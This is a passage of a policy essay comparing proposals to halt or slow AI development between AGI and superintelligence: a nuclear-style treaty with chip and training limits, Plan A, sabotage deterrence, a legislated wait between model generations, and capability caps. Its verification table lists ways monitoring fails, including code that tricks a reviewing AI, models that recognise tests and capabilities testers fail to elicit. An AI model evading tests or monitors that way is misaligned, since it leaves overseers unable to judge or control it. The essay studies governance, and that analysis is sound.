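Five cases are too few to separate four possible causes, especially when the cases were chosen with their outcomes already known. A different selection might show a weaker pattern. Technologies that people abandoned quietly, or that nobody tried to control, are easy to overlook. Secrecy also distorts the record. If Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad and the Soviet Union had survived, the Biological Weapons Convention might now look like the greatest success in the table. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the well-documented struggle over the Baruch Plan as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend learning more from how the people involved reasoned and made mistakes than from the result.

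None of these technologies could improve itself. Soviet scientists with a hidden stock of anthrax still had to design any deadlier strain themselves. Governments could misjudge each other's programmes for years and survive. If an AI were rapidly improving itself, the same delay in discovering a secret programme could be fatal, so these cases may make late detection look safer than it would be with AI. Mirror bacteria come closest to AI in this respect because they could reproduce and evolve without human help, but nobody knows how well they would do. According to KZ24 News, British science advisers have noted that a mirror structure might make it harder for bacteria to infect ordinary cells.

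Most of the cases also involved far less money than AI does. Nuclear and biological weapons had no ordinary customers, and biologists agreed to the 1974 moratorium before an industry had formed around recombinant DNA. Zaidi and Dafoe put the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at about $48 billion in 2011 prices. Anthropic's share offering alone raised $81 billion, from investors who expect the company to keep developing AI.

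## Proposed ways to stop or slow between AGI and superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a halt takes much of its structure from nuclear treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with anything like present methods. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test for that ability, the treaty would presume that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

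Scher and colleagues want the treaty in force before AGI exists. An AI that could automate AI research might find algorithms that make up for limits on hardware, so governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. That would require much more intrusive inspection. Aguirre thinks people could still curtail the progression once AGI exists, but by this reasoning, starting then would be much harder.

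### Limits on chips, training and research

The treaty would limit how many chips anyone may run unmonitored and how many operations a training run may use. The times in the table are for the largest unmonitored cluster the treaty would allow, with H100s working at 40% of peak speed.

| What the treaty limits | Limit | Time to reach it without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chips outside monitored sites | 16 H100s or the equivalent (about $500,000 in 2025) | – |
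| Training without approval and monitoring | 10²² operations | 18 days |
| Further training of models that already exist | 10²³ operations | 6 months |
| Training of new models | 10²⁴ operations | 5 years |

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, informants and inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory.

Scher and colleagues set the top limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that limit. But better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than Grok 4, used five or six times the limit. If training efficiency triples every year, developers could match Kimi K2.5 within the limit about a year and a half after its release, or after nine months if efficiency rises tenfold each year.

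The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances frontier AI or helps people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues dislike this but see no alternative. With efficiency tripling each year, in two and a half years a single H100 could do what sixteen do now, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly two years' progress at once. Monitored training runs would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

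Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the parameter r in the doubling-time formula is 1 and effort stays at 10% of today's level, the next doubling of software efficiency would take about nine years instead of seven and a half months. At 1%, it would take about ninety years. The calculation assumes that people do the hidden research. If AI systems did it instead, a secret laboratory would gain researchers as its software improved.

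### What inspectors could and could not check

Scher lists 28 ways to verify the research ban or make it easier to keep. The table groups the main ones by what inspectors would want to know.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone hiding a project? | Informants, interviews, spying, searches | A disciplined state programme with its own data centre |
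| Is a known laboratory doing banned research? | Resident auditors, automatic review of its code | Work done elsewhere, or code that tricks the reviewing AI |
| Does permitted training use new methods? | Review of all code run on monitored chips | Training on chips nobody has found |
| Is an AI doing banned research? | Automatic screening of what people ask it and what it produces | Disguised requests, or a small hidden cluster |
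| Could a model do such research? | Capability tests | Models that recognise a test, and skills the testers fail to bring out |

Some of the proposed methods already exist, but tools for checking what a chip is doing need substantial development. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the American government and industry start building these tools now, along with a fully verifiable data centre. No current method can set a firm upper bound on what a model can do.

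Small experiments are especially hard to police. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett that found about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The treaty would let anyone run 16 unmonitored. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheating laboratory would eventually need a bigger cluster. If it used a monitored one, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method in its code.

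A government with a secret data centre could avoid that check, and Scher considers this the hardest problem. A covert project now needs both skilled people and chips, but it would need only chips once AI can do the research. Fewer people would then know about the project, so there would be fewer potential informants, whom Scher ranks among the best ways to expose a hidden project. Even with its huge workforce, the Soviet biological weapons programme went unexposed for fourteen years.

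Formal inspection rights may help less than they seem to. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

### Who would run the treaty, and how it could fail

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's executive council, and all its decisions would need both to agree. Because the default is a ban, either could block a premature restart, but also a stricter limit. If algorithms suddenly improved, the head of the technical body could lower the training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Challenge inspections would also need the council's approval, which appears to let each government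 veto an inspection of its own sites, though the other could still monitor it with satellites and spies.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the coalition would have to include or restrain everyone else. It would deny AI chips to non-members and sanction violators, and its members could take further steps to disrupt a project. The treaty therefore addresses proliferation mainly through hardware. It could not recall published weights, and someone with 16 H100s could train an open-weight model further for six months before reaching the legal limit.

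Scher and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses in their proposed treaty. A hidden state project might succeed, or AI might come to need less compute. The chips would also still exist, so a government that left the treaty could restart quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give other countries a decade or more to respond, but people would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips. In 2025 they believed that the treaty would work if governments adopted it at once, but that governments were not yet willing to.

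### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly under joint supervision. This plan, called Plan A, would make AI research public instead of banning it. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese press report, gives the main dates.

| Years | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries pause work on new models but keep running old ones |
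| 2030 | Most other countries have joined them |
| 2030–2035 | AI improves, but only up to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | The cap stays while researchers learn to train honest AI and check that it is honest |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the cap, AI systems help check their successors, and superintelligence follows |

In the Plan A scenario, AI and robots do about 85% of all work by 2035. Plan A therefore keeps the world at AGI for years, whereas Scher and colleagues would stop development before AGI. Of these plans, Plan A is the closest to Aguirre's idea of curtailing the progression after AGI arrives.

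Under the plan, though, AGI spreads beyond a few companies, because everyone publishes their algorithms and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Publication also lets each government see what the other's companies are doing, which reduces the fear of a secret breakthrough. Governments control compute instead. Each side puts its newest computers where the other could destroy them, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A government that broke the agreement would risk losing the computers it needed to benefit from breaking it.

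The same openness would help a covert project, which could read everyone's best methods and would need only chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an unsigned summary, says governments would track 98.5% of chips. The remaining 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would amount to about 260,000 H100s, almost enough for the 10²⁷-operation training run described earlier. Those chips would be useful for such a run only if one party could collect many of them. A follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, says substantial uncertainty remains about covert projects.

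According to the summary, the plan assumes that people will need ten years to build computing power that nobody can track. If that period starts with the 2029 agreement, it will finish just before the cap ends. Buteau points out in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan also fails if better algorithms let small clusters train dangerous systems.

The politics may be harder than the technology. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote part of the scenario, it gives the United States unusual foresight and determination, while other countries behave as they naturally would. It therefore tests what a wise American government could achieve, which is much easier to show than that the United States will have such a government. In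 *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview, Kokotajlo says the cap could stay indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment, and that he expects them not to solve it in time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to deter a race without any agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Each state would know that it could not win, so none would try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and argues that it already describes the great powers'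 position. It recommends that governments make the threats explicit and build data centres away from cities.

The threat of attack on a rival's AI project reduces the expected gain from going first, which mattered more than the number of builders in the historical cases. It also requires no trust. But a state can respond only to what it detects. Radar and satellites can spot a missile launch, whereas an intelligence explosion driven by software could happen on chips that a company already uses to serve customers. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, a spy's report that took three months to arrive would miss as much progress as now takes two and a half years. A state that was unsure how far its rival had got would have to attack early, and perhaps hit a harmless project, or risk attacking too late.

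The other danger is escalation. If a cyberattack failed, the attacker would have to give up or use missiles, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. The threat of attack would also encourage each state to hide, harden and disperse its computers, which would make detection harder. Even a successful attack might only delay the victim, because it could have copies of its weights and code elsewhere.

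Deterrence works best against a few governments with large, visible data centres, and would do little against thousands of owners of an open-weight AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence with efforts to keep chips and weights from terrorists and other dangerous groups.

### A legal wait between generations

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asks for much less than a treaty. He wants Congress to bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the restriction to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days.

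If each generation of AI must help build the next, *n* generations take at least *n* waiting periods. The table shows how this limits the number of generations, and how much more efficient software could become in a year if each generation doubled its efficiency.

| Wait | Most generations in a year | Least time for ten generations | Most growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 4.6 months | 67-million-fold |
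| 60 days | 6 | 20 months | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 30 months | 16-fold |

A minimum wait between generations would stop the cycles of a runaway from getting ever shorter. Under the doubling-time formula, software efficiency doubles ten times in 21 months if r = 1.9 and the first doubling takes 6 months. If each doubling is a new generation and none can take less than 90 days, ten doublings take at least 34 months. Every later doubling would also take at least 90 days, so efficiency could not become infinite in a finite time.

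Even with a 90-day wait between generations, efficiency could grow 10,000-fold in a year if each generation were ten times as efficient as the last. Developers would have a reason to take larger steps, because the wait would be the same however big the improvement. They could also release many small improvements and claim that none was significant, so regulators would have to decide when small improvements together count as significant.

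In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who co-wrote Plan A, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the wait. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. The figures are medians of very wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
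|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delay is longer at the second milestone than at the first, as expected if the wait matters more when AI improves faster. By comparison, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

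With a law, American companies would not have to fear that a domestic rival would skip the wait, but the law would not bind foreign rivals. Suppose an American developer is two generations ahead and produces a new generation every 90 days, while a foreign rival produces one every 30. The rival would catch up in about three months. Amodei would try to prevent this by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and blocking its remote access to data centres, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He would also protect model weights and crack down on distillation. These measures would also slow proliferation, but they would not stop an American developer from publishing its weights.

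The wait is one of five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. The government could block an unsafe model's release, training or internal use. In principle, this power could stop development altogether, whereas a fixed wait would only delay it.

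### How far above people?

Altman and Brockman propose a cap on superintelligence that would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would also have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the thresholds build on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

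OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Developers can calculate it with little computation, and OpenAI has published its own progress. But the score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would need a common test that none of them had trained on.

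Perplexity is also a poor measure of distance from human ability. Language models already predict text better than people do, yet people remain better at some other work. A model can become much more useful without predicting text better if its developer teaches it to use tools or gives it longer to think. Limiting a model's perplexity would not restrict how many copies run or how fast, and superintelligence as Aguirre describes it gets part of its power from speed and numbers.

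OpenAI gives no figure for the limit and does not say who would enforce it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman calls it a "high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot. Common standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution for companies that accepted them. The proposal does not yet include a way to deal with a company that refuses, or with someone who obtains a model's weights and trains it past the limit.

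### One or two years, or many

Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first and deprive the world of great benefits, and he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used the time to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

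Lifland supports much of Amodei's proposal but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown of the necessary length probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

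Even Amodei's "year or two" could exceed the American lead, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months. A delay that long would be easier to fit within the lead if followers slow down when they have less to copy. They do in Gan's model, where a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has halted. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo makes the same argument for regulating at home first and then inviting China to do the same. A one-year slowdown might therefore be possible without China's agreement, but a slowdown of many years almost certainly would not be.

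Nobody knows how long the safety work will take. Amodei is right that its difficulty depends partly on how carefully developers work, but that doesn't show that a year or two is enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Lifland's estimate is a judgement too, and if he is wrong, his plan would delay medicines and other benefits for years. The plan could also defeat its own purpose if a long pause gave a hidden project time to overtake everyone else.

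They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, while Lifland would cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Rodriguez and Cox give the example of reserving 80% of a company's compute for customers and leaving 20% for research. Inspectors could count chips more easily than judge whether safeguards are adequate. But a fixed share would not rule out an intelligence explosion if better software could make up for the lack of additional compute.

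Some would go further than Amodei, and others not as far. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. They would prepare now by deciding which levels of automated research would be too dangerous. A company that passed one of these levels would have incentives to move resources to safer work.

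### Who checks the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to ensure that the people who could shut it down stay honest. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors.

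A regulator could fail by letting a dangerous project go ahead, or by abusing its power over safe ones. Amodei's plan partly protects against the first failure. Congress would write the minimum wait into law, so a weak agency could decline to extend it but could not waive it. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and courts to hold companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. If the agency missed a danger, a state legislature might still act, though probably too slowly in a runaway.

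The proposals offer less protection against abuse. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, despite what he calls "many huge problems", because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests. An agency that could block training at every leading company could still favour one of them or exempt military work. Separate bodies that must all approve, as in Buterin's permit scheme, would be harder to corrupt than a single agency, but any one of them could block safe work.
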